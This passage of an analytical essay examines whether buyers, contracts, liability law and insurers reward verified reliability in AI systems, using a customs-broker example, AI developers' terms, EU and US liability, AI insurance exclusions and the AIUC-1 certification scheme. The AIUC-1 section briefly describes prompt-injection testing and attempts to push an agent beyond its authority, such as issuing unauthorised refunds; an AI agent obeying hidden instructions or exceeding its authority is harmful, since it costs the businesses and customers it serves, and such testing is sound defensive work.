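The participants would pay about $23 more for a speaker with no security information than for one whose label disclosed poor protection. The label in Johnson and colleagues' study was less alarming, which may explain why it attracted buyers. So under a voluntary scheme, a maker with a bad enough result does better by leaving the label off. In Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023), Emami-Naeini recommends making labels mandatory for this reason.

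### From answers to purchases

People often say they would pay more than they really would, because a hypothetical answer doesn't commit them to paying. Researchers disagree about how large this gap is. Emami-Naeini and colleagues think it is large enough to make hypothetical surveys inaccurate, while *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) cites earlier work in which real and hypothetical offers were often fairly similar. Johnson and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by warning participants about it before they chose.

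Vetrivel and colleagues compared almost four years of sales at a large Dutch online retailer with a consumer association's test results. A device whose security and privacy rating was 1.5 points higher, on a ten-point scale, sold 56% more at the same price. The link weakened as prices rose, which is discouraging for sellers hoping to charge a large premium. These are correlations, and a well-run company might both make more secure devices and market them better. The figures also measure how many people bought a device, not how much extra they would have paid for it.

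Surveys by companies with something to sell are much weaker evidence. Garg's *Proof Before Premium* reports on interviews by G2, which runs a business-software review site. Of 558 people who discussed paying more for AI, 66% would accept a modest increase if the seller justified it, and 14% would refuse any. But nobody was spending money, "modest" is vague, and the extra price was for AI in general, not for evidence about its failures. G2 used AI to analyse the transcripts and gives neither dates nor countries for the interviews. Many interviewees were sellers. Among those with clear views on how to charge for AI, G2 counted 160 vendors and 151 buyers.

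In G2's survey, only 5% of respondents gave accuracy and quality as the main justification for spending on AI, compared with 64% who gave efficiency. Even allowing for the survey's poor method, this suggests that sellers should not expect businesses to ask about failure rates unprompted.

Laleva (2026), in *New Research From Usercentrics*, reports that more than half of 11,000 consumers would pay 7% more for brands that are open about how they use AI with customers' data. Usercentrics sells privacy software, and the respondents did not have to spend any money. Openness also doesn't show that a system is safe, because a company can be open about one that often fails.

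Results from consumers may not carry over to companies. A household buying a $60 speaker can hardly calculate its expected loss from a break-in, so the extra it pays for security partly reflects how worried it feels. A customs broker knows roughly what a wrong declaration costs and has less reason to pay more than that. But a manager who fears blame may pay for a well-known certificate even if it means little.

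Unlike a household, a company can also test a product before buying it. But ruling out a serious error rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 expert-checked declarations, or $150,000 at $5 each. A broker that files 100,000 declarations a year could not gain that much from a tested system in its first year. An assessor could run the test once and split the cost among dozens of brokers.

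## Who pays when an AI system fails

Suppose a customs broker uses an application that a software vendor built on a general model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The model puts the wrong tariff code on a declaration, and the importer who hired the broker loses $20,000 in fines and delays. The importer claims from the broker first, because its contract is with the broker. The broker can then try to recover the money from the vendor, and the vendor from the developer. Their contracts and the law determine how much each of them pays, including the broker, which bought the AI application.

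### How contracts divide the loss

A disclaimer is a statement that the seller does not promise the product will work. A cap limits the total compensation a customer can claim. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages from a particular kind of claim.

Under its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic supplies its models' output "as is" and does not promise that it is accurate. Customers have to decide whether the output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it. If something goes wrong, they cannot claim lost profits or other indirect losses, and can claim at most what they paid Anthropic in the previous 12 months. As far as the law allows, these limits also apply to claims for negligence and defective products. Anthropic does indemnify paying customers, without a cap, but only against claims that its services or their output infringe someone's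 intellectual property.

OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement also makes customers solely responsible for how they use the output and caps liability at 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A vendor that builds an application on OpenAI's models must also indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims about that application, so if an importer sued OpenAI directly, the vendor might end up paying. Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which covers claims about the customer's own data and about uses that break Anthropic's rules.

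OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, add that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Under the terms, users are responsible for what OpenAI's agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Banks are taking a similar position. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from AI agents with the client.

Developers probably cover copyright claims but not mistakes because they know what they trained on, while the cost of a mistake depends on what the customer was doing. The same wrong number could waste a minute of one customer's time or lead another to injure a patient.

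Caps matter most when a product is cheap compared with the harm it can do. Suppose the vendor serves 40 brokers who each file 100,000 declarations a year. With one serious error in 10,000, importers lose $8 million a year. The brokers pay the vendor 50 cents per declaration, the vendor pays the developer 5 cents, and both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. If the brokers compensate the importers in full and every claim succeeds up to the cap, the loss divides like this:

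| Party | Fees received per year | Loss it bears | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $200,000 | $200,000 | 2.5% |
| Vendor | $2 million | $1.8 million | 22.5% |
| 40 brokers | (paid by importers) | $6 million | 75% |

The developer and the vendor would probably pay less than this. A court might treat an importer's fines as an indirect loss, which the terms exclude, or hold that a vendor who accepted the output "as is" has no claim. The brokers would then bear the whole $8 million. But if the brokers limit their own liability to $5,000 per declaration, the importers bear at least three-quarters of the loss, and a broker would pay no premium for the verified narrow system in the original example. Developers' disclaimers therefore help sellers of assurance by leaving the loss with the business that chooses the product, but brokers' disclaimers hurt those sellers by shifting most of the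 loss to importers.

A seller of a verified narrow system could also offer to bear the loss itself. If its system fails once in 100,000 declarations, promising full compensation would cost it an average of 20 cents per declaration. The same promise would cost the seller of the general model $2.00. A broker who can't judge a test report can still compare two guarantees, so a careful seller can stand out by offering a generous one. The guarantee is only worth having if the seller will be able to pay.

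### European product liability

A contract doesn't bind an injured person who isn't a party to it. In the EU, the revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and, for the first time, expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Januschewsky (2026) adds in *Neue Produkthaftung* that manufacturers can also be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update while they control the software.

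A company that sells an AI agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if another company developed the model. The developer can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the injured person may claim the full amount from either, and neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person. If the vendor pays, a liability cap in its contract with the developer can still affect how much it recovers from the developer.

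The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, expects more claims because the directive covers property damage of any amount. But ActuIA points out that it does not cover lost money. Companies can't claim under it either. The contracts therefore still determine who bears the importer's $20,000 loss, while a patient injured by a faulty AI system can claim from its manufacturer. This gives vendors of medical software a new reason to want assurance about the models they build on. Clinics may have slightly less reason to want it, since the vendor will bear more of the loss.

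Most EU countries were late in adopting the rules. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished adopting them. Twelve countries had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Seven were at an early stage, and five had made no visible progress. According to Januschewsky, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Where a country has no new law, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive alone to sue a private company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

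A companion law would have helped with some of the losses that the directive leaves out. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims, which can include financial losses and claims by companies where national law allows them. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

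*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was enough. The Act imposes duties on companies and lets regulators fine them, but it doesn't give an injured person a claim for compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed another supporter of new rules, the Italian Socialist Brando Benifei, about how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies.

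### American courts

In the United States, an injured person can usually sue a company for negligence, which requires proving that the company failed to take reasonable care. Strict product liability requires proving only that the product was defective, but it doesn't apply to services.

The leading ruling on who pays when an AI system fails came in May 2025, in a case about Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google. Winston & Strawn (2025) explain that the federal court treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects were in its design. The judge also let the claim against Google continue because Google had allegedly contributed technology to the app and could be liable as a component maker. A model developer could face the same argument if a vendor's application built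 on its model hurts someone.

The ruling carries limited weight because the judge had to assume that the mother's allegations were true, and no trial tested them. Fortune (2026) reported that Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle this case and other families' cases without admitting liability.

Later suits raise the same questions. A commentary from AEI, an American think tank, says the parties in two suits against OpenAI over deaths, *Raine* and *First County Bank*, disagree about whether a chatbot is a product or a service that delivers speech. Its author argues that the constitutional right to free speech protects chatbots' output, which would defeat most such claims. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's more traditional defence that it could not have known what a user planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

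The case most like an ordinary product failure is a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that wrong medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay seeking care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs.

OpenAI won a defamation case in a Georgia court in May 2025, partly because of its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The radio host Mark Walters had sued after a journalist using ChatGPT received a false statement that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge also relied on OpenAI's efforts to reduce such mistakes.

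None of this helps the importer much. American courts generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses, which they leave to contracts. But companies that deploy AI may still be liable for its mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's website chatbot misinformed him about discounted fares. The airline had argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot told him.

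### Whether assurance lowers liability

If a certificate protected its holder in court, the holder would be paying partly for that protection. US medical device law comes closest to this. Federal law bars states from imposing device safety requirements that differ from, or add to, the federal ones, and a jury's verdict against a manufacturer can count as such a requirement.

Charles Riegel was injured when a catheter burst in his artery. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the catheter's premarket approval, a full review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) of evidence that a device is safe and effective, blocked his claims under state law. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker part that went through 510(k) clearance, a lighter review in which a manufacturer mainly has to show that its device is substantially equivalent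 to one already on the market. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and 20 on a clearance.

A manufacturer thus gets strong legal protection only if it provides strong evidence. Even then, patients can sue if the manufacturer violates an FDA requirement and state law prohibits the same conduct. Most medical AI in the United States has reached the market through 510(k) clearance, which gives its makers little protection. IDx-DR took a third route, De Novo, which is for new kinds of devices with low or moderate risk. Courts have not settled how far that route blocks lawsuits.

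Patients bear the cost of this protection. Riegel had to absorb losses he might otherwise have recovered. Clinics may not benefit either, because the ruling protects the manufacturer, and a patient can still sue a clinic for using the device carelessly.

European law gives certified products less protection from liability. Meeting the safety rules doesn't block a claim, though courts consider it when deciding whether a product was defective. Courts presume a defect if the product broke mandatory rules meant to prevent the kind of harm suffered. If the injured person has a plausible case, the manufacturer must disclose relevant evidence, and courts also presume a defect if it refuses. Papakonstantinou and colleagues worried that a company's records of its system's weaknesses would help people suing it, but the new rules make it riskier to have no test records.

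Some American politicians want a legal safe harbour for AI, which would protect companies from certain lawsuits if they meet set conditions. Early versions of California's Senate Bill 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems and given certified developers a defence in some injury cases. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would shield developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their AI, if the developers publish documentation about how it works and fails. Texas already gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework, but only against the state's enforcement of its AI law.

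The California bill would have rewarded outside assessment, which is assurance if the assessor checks how the system behaves. The RISE Act rewards disclosure, and the Texas law rewards good procedures. The RISE Act could still unintentionally increase demand for assurance. If a doctor can't recover anything from the developer, the doctor bears more of the loss, so it is worth paying a higher premium for a safer tool.

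Critics of safe harbours object that injured people lose compensation and that private certifiers will compete for developers' business by being lenient. The customs example suggests another problem. If sellers would otherwise pay for every failure, immunity saves the narrow system's seller 20 cents per declaration and the general model's seller $2.00. A safe harbour with an easily obtained certificate would therefore most benefit the sellers of the least reliable products, and would remove $1.80 per declaration of the narrow system's cost advantage.

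### One developer and many customers

Tsoy asks how the division of losses affects spending on safety. In his model, a developer decides how much safety training to give its language model, then bargains with each customer over a fee. Each customer can then add safety training for its own use before competing with the others by choosing how much to produce. Only the customers pay for accidents, much as in the contracts above.

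A customer's cost per unit of output is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the developer's safety training and k is the customer's, both measured in training examples. The number a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, and b is the extra cost of accidents that training can prevent. The exponent β determines how quickly that extra cost falls. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1, so the developer's general examples help less than examples from the customer's own business.

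Each customer aims for a certain total level of safety and makes up whatever the developer hasn't provided. Competition pushes that level above the one that would maximise everyone's combined profits, because sales taken from a rival don't benefit the industry as a whole. With five customers selling moderately similar services and β equal to 1, Tsoy's equations give a safety level about 53% above the level that maximises combined profits.

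With five customers, safety falls about 3% short of the best level once the benefits consumers get from buying the services are included, and with ten it would exceed that level by about 3%. Neither figure counts the direct harm that accidents do to consumers.

The developer, which has to bargain for its share of the benefit, tends to do too little safety training. With flat subscription fees, equal bargaining power and ρ at 0.5, it does about a quarter of the amount that would maximise combined profits. As long as customers fill the gap, the final products are no less safe, but five customers each pay for work that the developer could have done once. The final products can be less safe when customers leave all the training to the developer.

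In an extension of the model, Tsoy finds that moving part of the existing liability from customers to the developer changes neither safety nor profits, because the developer charges higher fees to compensate. Adding liability for harm that nobody in the chain paid for before increases safety spending if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the new costs mainly reduce profits, and companies may spend less on safety.

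A minimum safety standard also raises spending if it is set above the level customers would choose, but a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market or lead customers to do without AI. Subsidies raise spending without cutting profits, but taxpayers pay for them.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that customers are alike, AI lowers their costs only slightly, and regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that smaller errors become rarer in a predictable way as training increases. No accident in the model is large enough to bankrupt anyone. If customers could go bankrupt, it would matter which company was liable, because the developer might be the only one able to pay.

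### Firms that cannot pay

A company can't lose more than it has, which creates what lawyers call the judgment-proof problem. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed its consequences in 1986. Suppose a start-up with $2 million in assets sells software that calculates drug doses, and each year there is a 1 in 500 chance of a fault that causes $100 million of harm. The expected harm is $200,000 a year, but the start-up's own expected loss is only $4,000. Spending $50,000 on extra testing would halve the risk and spare patients $100,000 of expected harm, but it would cut the start-up's own expected loss by only $2,000. The start-up does better by skipping the testing, and can then undercut a larger company that has enough at stake to pay for it.

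AI is likely to make such sellers more common, because one person can now build and sell software that used to need a team. Januschewsky, who works in communications in Austria, builds his own tools with Anthropic's coding assistant and planned to start testing an email app with outside users in December 2026. He argues that the new liability rules matter more than the AI Act for small firms that build software. But liability without fault gives a seller little reason to be careful once the possible harm far exceeds what the seller owns.

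European law lets an injured person claim the full amount from any liable company, including the maker of a defective component. If the start-up is bankrupt, a patient can try to show that the underlying model was defective and claim from its developer. Developers would then have a reason to ask who is building medical products on their models and how well those products have been tested. The developer is liable only if the model itself was defective, so it owes nothing if the start-up's own code caused the wrong dose.

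One concession in the directive weakens the incentive. A manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product can agree in advance not to recover compensation from that company. Small suppliers with enough bargaining power will ask for this, and the larger manufacturer then has to check their software itself.

How much a buyer can recover depends on both the seller's wealth and its contract. A large developer could easily repay the broker's $20,000 loss, but if its liability is capped at last year's fees and the broker paid $5,000, the broker bears the other $15,000. A small vendor with $2 million and no cap can cover 100 such losses. It can't cover a fault that puts the same wrong code on thousands of declarations in one week, which could happen with a narrow system used by many brokers. A buyer who relies on a guarantee therefore needs to know how many other customers hold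 the same one, or whether an insurer backs it.

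## Whether insurers reward assurance

An insurer that covers an AI system's failures needs to know how often the system fails. Like an outside assessor, it can spread the cost of testing across many customers, but it also loses money if it misjudges the result. Insurers could therefore do the checking that a small customs broker can't afford. They could then reward assurance by charging less to insure certified systems, offering them higher limits (the most a policy will pay), or refusing to cover uncertified systems.

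### How insurance changes the buyer's calculation

Suppose the broker buys a policy that pays for every serious error, and the insurer charges $1.40 for each dollar of claims it expects. On 100,000 declarations a year, the general model makes about ten serious errors costing $20,000 each, so an accurately priced policy costs $280,000. The narrow system makes about one, so its policy costs $28,000.

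A fully insured broker bears none of the loss from errors, so it gains from preventing them only through a lower premium. If the policy requires the broker to keep checking its declarations, the narrow system still saves 50 cents on checking but does work worth a dollar less than the general model's.

| How the insurer sets its price | Policy with general model | Policy with narrow system | Largest assurance premium per declaration |
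|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | none | none | $1.30 |
| Same price for both | $280,000 | $280,000 | −$0.50 |
| 10% off for the narrow system | $280,000 | $252,000 | −$0.22 |
| Price follows the failure rate | $280,000 | $28,000 | $2.02 |

Insurance can eliminate the extra amount buyers will pay for assurance. If the insurer can't tell the two systems apart, the broker chooses the general model and the insurer pays for the extra errors. The broker will pay more for the narrow system only if the insurance discount for using it exceeds about 18%. A deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays, restores some of the incentive to choose the narrow system. With a $5,000 deductible and the same insurance price for both systems, the broker bears a quarter of each loss but still needs the narrow system to be at least 5 cents cheaper than the general model.

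Higher limits matter when one fault can cause many losses at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance each year that a fault puts the wrong code on 250 declarations, and that the broker could then owe $5 million. Raising its limit from $1 million to $5 million would save it $20,000 a year on average and cost about $28,000 a year. A broker worth $5 million may accept that average loss to avoid ruin.

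Insurers could create the largest price premium by refusing to cover uncertified systems. If importers who supply $300,000 of the broker's yearly profit insist that it carry AI insurance, a certificate that lets the broker get that insurance is worth up to $3.00 per declaration. But that value doesn't depend on the failure rate, so a lax certificate would be worth as much as a strict one.

### The spread of exclusions

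Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses from it by default. Lawyers call this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Insurers have begun to end it by adding clauses, called exclusions, that remove losses caused by AI from a policy.

Many American insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In 2025 ISO published exclusions for generative AI, and they became available for general liability policies in January 2026. General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and property damage that a business causes. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's descriptions of three clauses:

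- CG 40 47 removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover for a business's products and completed work.

The best available count comes from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace for contractors. It had identified 4,078 state filing records by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, according to Rosanes (2026) in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. There had been none in mid-2025. One insurer can account for many of these records because filings in each state are counted separately, and the count doesn't show how many customers' policies contain an exclusion.

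*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. It lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and W.R. Berkley among the insurers that filed. AIG has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI, also distinguished filing an exclusion from using it when interviewed for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

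The exclusions depend on a product's technology, regardless of the evidence supporting the product. CG 40 47 applies to trained models that can create content or responses. It could remove cover for a thoroughly tested narrow system built on a language model but leave it in place for an untested program that only sorts loan applications. Berkley's proposed wording is broader and excludes claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI.

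An exclusion can still increase demand for assurance, because the buyer then bears the loss. If the broker's professional liability policy covers AI errors at the same price for every system, the broker needs a 50-cent discount to choose the narrow system. If the insurer excludes those errors, the broker would pay $1.30 extra for the narrow system. But the broker has to know that it has lost coverage, and Kenneally believes most companies don't. CSIS worries that other companies will respond by using less AI.

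### Insurance that names AI

Some insurers sell affirmative cover, which is insurance that expressly covers losses caused by AI. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, comes closest to rewarding assurance. The insurer and customer agree on an accuracy level or error rate for a particular use, and the policy pays if the system does worse. CSIS reports that Munich Re itself evaluated a mortgage-screening tool that it insures.

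This kind of policy suits narrow systems. A company selling AI for customs declarations could promise fewer than one serious error per 100,000 declarations, and the insurer could test that promise. No single error rate would be meaningful for a model that writes contracts, code and poems, though an insurer could set one for a general model doing a single job.

Other policies cover a broader range of failures. Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, covers inaccurate output and poor performance, with limits of up to $25 million. Testudo's policy, launched in January 2026, covers lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI. AXA XL added AI cover to its cyber policy in 2024, but only for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, which excludes businesses that simply use ChatGPT.

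More AI insurance became available during 2026. CFC announced explicit AI cover in June. In September, it extended that cover to intellectual property insurance (Recamara, 2026, *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*). Cowbell launched a standalone AI agent liability policy for small firms in November (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*). The start-up Harbor plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business, 2026, *AI exclusions are spreading*).

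Coverage limits remain low compared with the losses AI could cause. CSIS says specialist policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. Underwriters often can't see which models a customer uses or whether its safeguards work. They also fear that a fault in one model could cause thousands of claims at once. If 10,000 companies each held a $5 million policy and the same general model failed for all of them, insurers could owe $50 billion. If a narrow system failed for 40 brokers with the same coverage, insurers could owe $200 million. Insurers therefore have a reason to offer narrow systems higher limits, unless those systems run on the same general model.

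In a 2025 survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for policies that expressly covered generative AI. But the question was hypothetical, and companies that would pay more to be compensated for AI losses may not pay more for a safer system.

### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, links certification directly to insurance. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insuring AI agents would be mainstream within a few years, because agents are meant to do the work themselves, which creates more liability. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare this approach to Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia, which rewarded safer buildings. Dattani also co-founded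 AIUC, and Trout consults for it.

*Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* (Stan, 2026) reports that AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, has 51 requirements covering data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, explains how the standard addresses the risk of an agent paying an unauthorised refund. The agent may use only approved payment tools, has transaction limits, and logs every use of a tool. A tester then tries to make it exceed its authority.

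Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes how a company gets certified:

1. AIUC compares the company's documents and safeguards with the standard.
2. AIUC helps the company fix any gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic tests. Some use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as an email.
4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the company meets the standard.

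The process usually takes four to eight weeks. Schellman was the first authorised auditor. The British standards company BSI also audits operational controls for the scheme, as it explains in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, and the accounting firm Sensiba has provisional accreditation.

The voice-AI company ElevenLabs announced its certification and a linked insurance policy on 11 February 2026. Fieldguide (2026), which makes AI for audit and advisory firms, announced its certificate in May. Lovable, whose product writes software, followed in August.

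ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Its insurance policy can cover an agent that gives a customer incorrect information. According to Coverager's *ElevenLabs secures AI agent insurance*, the policy can also cover agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. ElevenLabs credits "leading insurers" but doesn't name them or give the policy's limit or price.

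Stan reports that customers of a certified agent are insured through Lloyd's, which implies that cover comes with the certificate. But ElevenLabs says certification "enables" insurance, which suggests that a company still has to arrange a policy. Buyers therefore have reason to ask to see the policy as well as the certificate.

ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't include a failure rate, and the test results can't be converted directly into one for ordinary use because the testers were trying to cause failures. Even if the 5,835 tests had resembled ordinary work and the agents had passed them all, the result would rule out only failure rates above about one in 1,900. The customs broker needs evidence about rates of one in 100,000. The results are useful evidence about known kinds of attack, but they don't provide the failure rate an insurer needs to price the policy.

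### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the related insurance. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings. The company seeking certification also chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit.

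AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money because they would have to pay when certified agents failed. This liability is a better safeguard than a website seal, but its strength depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears. If other insurers carry most of the risk, AIUC could gain more from another customer than it would lose on that customer's claims.

Zeltser still thinks the reports are useful evidence that someone has tested an agent's controls. He advises buyers to check which model version, tools and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

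### Certified agents built on general models

CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* recommends AIUC-1 certification to organisations whose agents are built on generative models. The certificate can therefore help general models compete with verified narrow systems. If an agent built on Claude or GPT can get certified and insured for customs work, the seller of a separately trained customs model loses part of its advantage.

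The certificate doesn't cover the general model for every use, however. AIUC argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't show that a particular agent is properly controlled, so the assessment has to include the agent's instructions, tools, permissions and human approvals. The insurable product is then an agent with a defined job, even if the model inside it could do thousands of others.

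Certifying such an agent may cost much less than building and testing a new model. ElevenLabs estimates that agents built on its platform are up to 75% of the way to certification, and one customer's agent for property enquiries completed certification in four weeks. But AIUC says that changes such as a new model version, changed instructions or new tools should trigger reassessment. It prefers to repeat only the affected tests if the company can show that the rest of the system is unchanged.

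No named insurer appears to have published a discount for a certified AI system. In Deploy Securely's *Insuring AI in an agentic future*, AIUC's standard lead, Emil Bender Lassen, discussed how the standard drives insurance rates. Certification therefore probably affects AIUC's prices, but by an unknown amount.

The anonymous website Agent Insured lists prices of €120,000 to €400,000 or more for coverage limits of €15 million to €25 million, and €90,000 to €300,000 for companies with certification, a discount of about 25%. But the site doesn't link these figures to any named insurer, and they apply to certificates other than AIUC-1. If the 25% discount were real, it would justify the broker paying 20 cents more per declaration for the narrow model, as long as the general model couldn't get the same certificate.

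### What cyber insurers changed

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, developed much as AI insurance is developing now. Insurers excluded these losses from ordinary policies, and specialists sold separate cover. CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study insurance and cybersecurity, concluded in research cited by CSIS that cyber insurers did little to improve security. The insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they may have helped finance further attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff later wrote about AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

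Tech Policy Press' *Why insurers may unwittingly become AI safety champions* is more optimistic. It credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) standard. Both accounts can be right, because an underwriter can easily ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication but will find it much harder to judge whether its whole network is secure. AI insurers may likewise reward a few visible safeguards before they reward low failure rates.

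Insurers can't simply reuse the cyber checklist for AI. Kenneally examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them, or 92%, she found no standard cyber control that would have helped. An AI system can invent a legal citation without anyone breaking into a computer. Her company would benefit if insurers looked for new evidence, and public reports probably overrepresent striking failures, but the basic point is sound because a password check can't show whether an AI system gave the right tariff code.

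### Pricing cars from their records

Car insurers have moved further towards pricing an AI system by its results. In 2024 Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, and Waymo compared claims involving Waymo's driverless cars with claims involving human drivers. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims. Human drivers would have had about 78 property damage claims and 26 injury claims over the same distance. Waymo's part in the study is a reason for caution. Two injury claims is a small number, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain such a large difference.

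The study used loss records and did not require proof that the driving software was correct. Insurers could assess other AI systems the same way if someone recorded failures, traced each one to the right system and knew how often people used that system. Cars meet these conditions unusually well because owners report crashes and vehicles record mileage.

In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade offered Tesla owners about 50% off its per-mile price for miles driven by Tesla's Full Self-Driving system. According to Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026), Tesla's vehicle data lets Lemonade distinguish these miles from miles driven by a person. Lemonade also promised further cuts as the software became safer. Electrek notes that Tesla's own insurance business had offered a discount of at most 10%.

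The saving on a whole bill is less than 50%. Pay-per-mile customers also pay a fixed base rate, and the Tesla discount is available only in some states, according to NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026*. If a driver pays a $50 monthly base rate and 5 cents a mile for 1,000 miles, using the software for half of them cuts the $100 bill by $12.50.

The discount is also weaker evidence about the software than the Waymo record. ProgramBusiness' *Lemonade Announces Rate Cuts for Tesla Drivers Using Full Self-Driving Software* notes that a driver must supervise the Tesla system at all times, so the price reflects the person and the software together. Drivers may use the system mostly on easier roads. InsideEVs found it unclear what data Lemonade used to show that the system was safer than a human driver. Lemonade may also have accepted a lower profit to attract Tesla owners.

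Insurers that base premiums on claims records favour systems that many people already use. A new narrow system has no claims history, even if its proof is excellent, while a widely used general model could build one quickly for a common job. This disadvantage may not last long. If 40 brokers file 4 million declarations a year, the general model would cause about 400 serious errors and the narrow system about 40, so a year of complete claims data would make the difference obvious. Until then, the narrow system's seller needs an insurer that will accept tests or proofs instead of a claims history.

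Records are much less useful for rare disasters. If each declaration carries a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a ship fire, those 40 brokers would cause one fire every 25 years on average. An insurer would have to price that risk from tests, proofs or expert judgement, and each new version of the software could change the risk long before the first claim.

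## Rules that require assurance before purchase or sale

An insurer can make an uncertified AI system more expensive to use, but a legislature or a large customer can rule it out. Three kinds of rule affect what a certified system can charge:

- A sales rule bars uncertified products from the market, as the law does with new medicines.
- A purchaser's rule bars them from one organisation's budget, as the US government tried to do for computer security in 1987.
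- A payment rule leaves every product on sale but reimburses buyers only for using certified ones.

Suppose the general model costs the customs broker 50 cents per declaration. Working without AI would cost $6.00 in extra staff time and be as accurate as the narrow system. The table shows the most the broker would pay per declaration for a certified narrow system.

| Rule | Broker bears the whole loss | Broker bears a quarter of the loss |
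|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1.80 | $0.45 |
| Payment rule that gives the broker $2.00 | $3.80 | $2.45 |
| Purchaser's rule, on that purchaser's declarations | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Sales rule | $6.00 | $6.00 |

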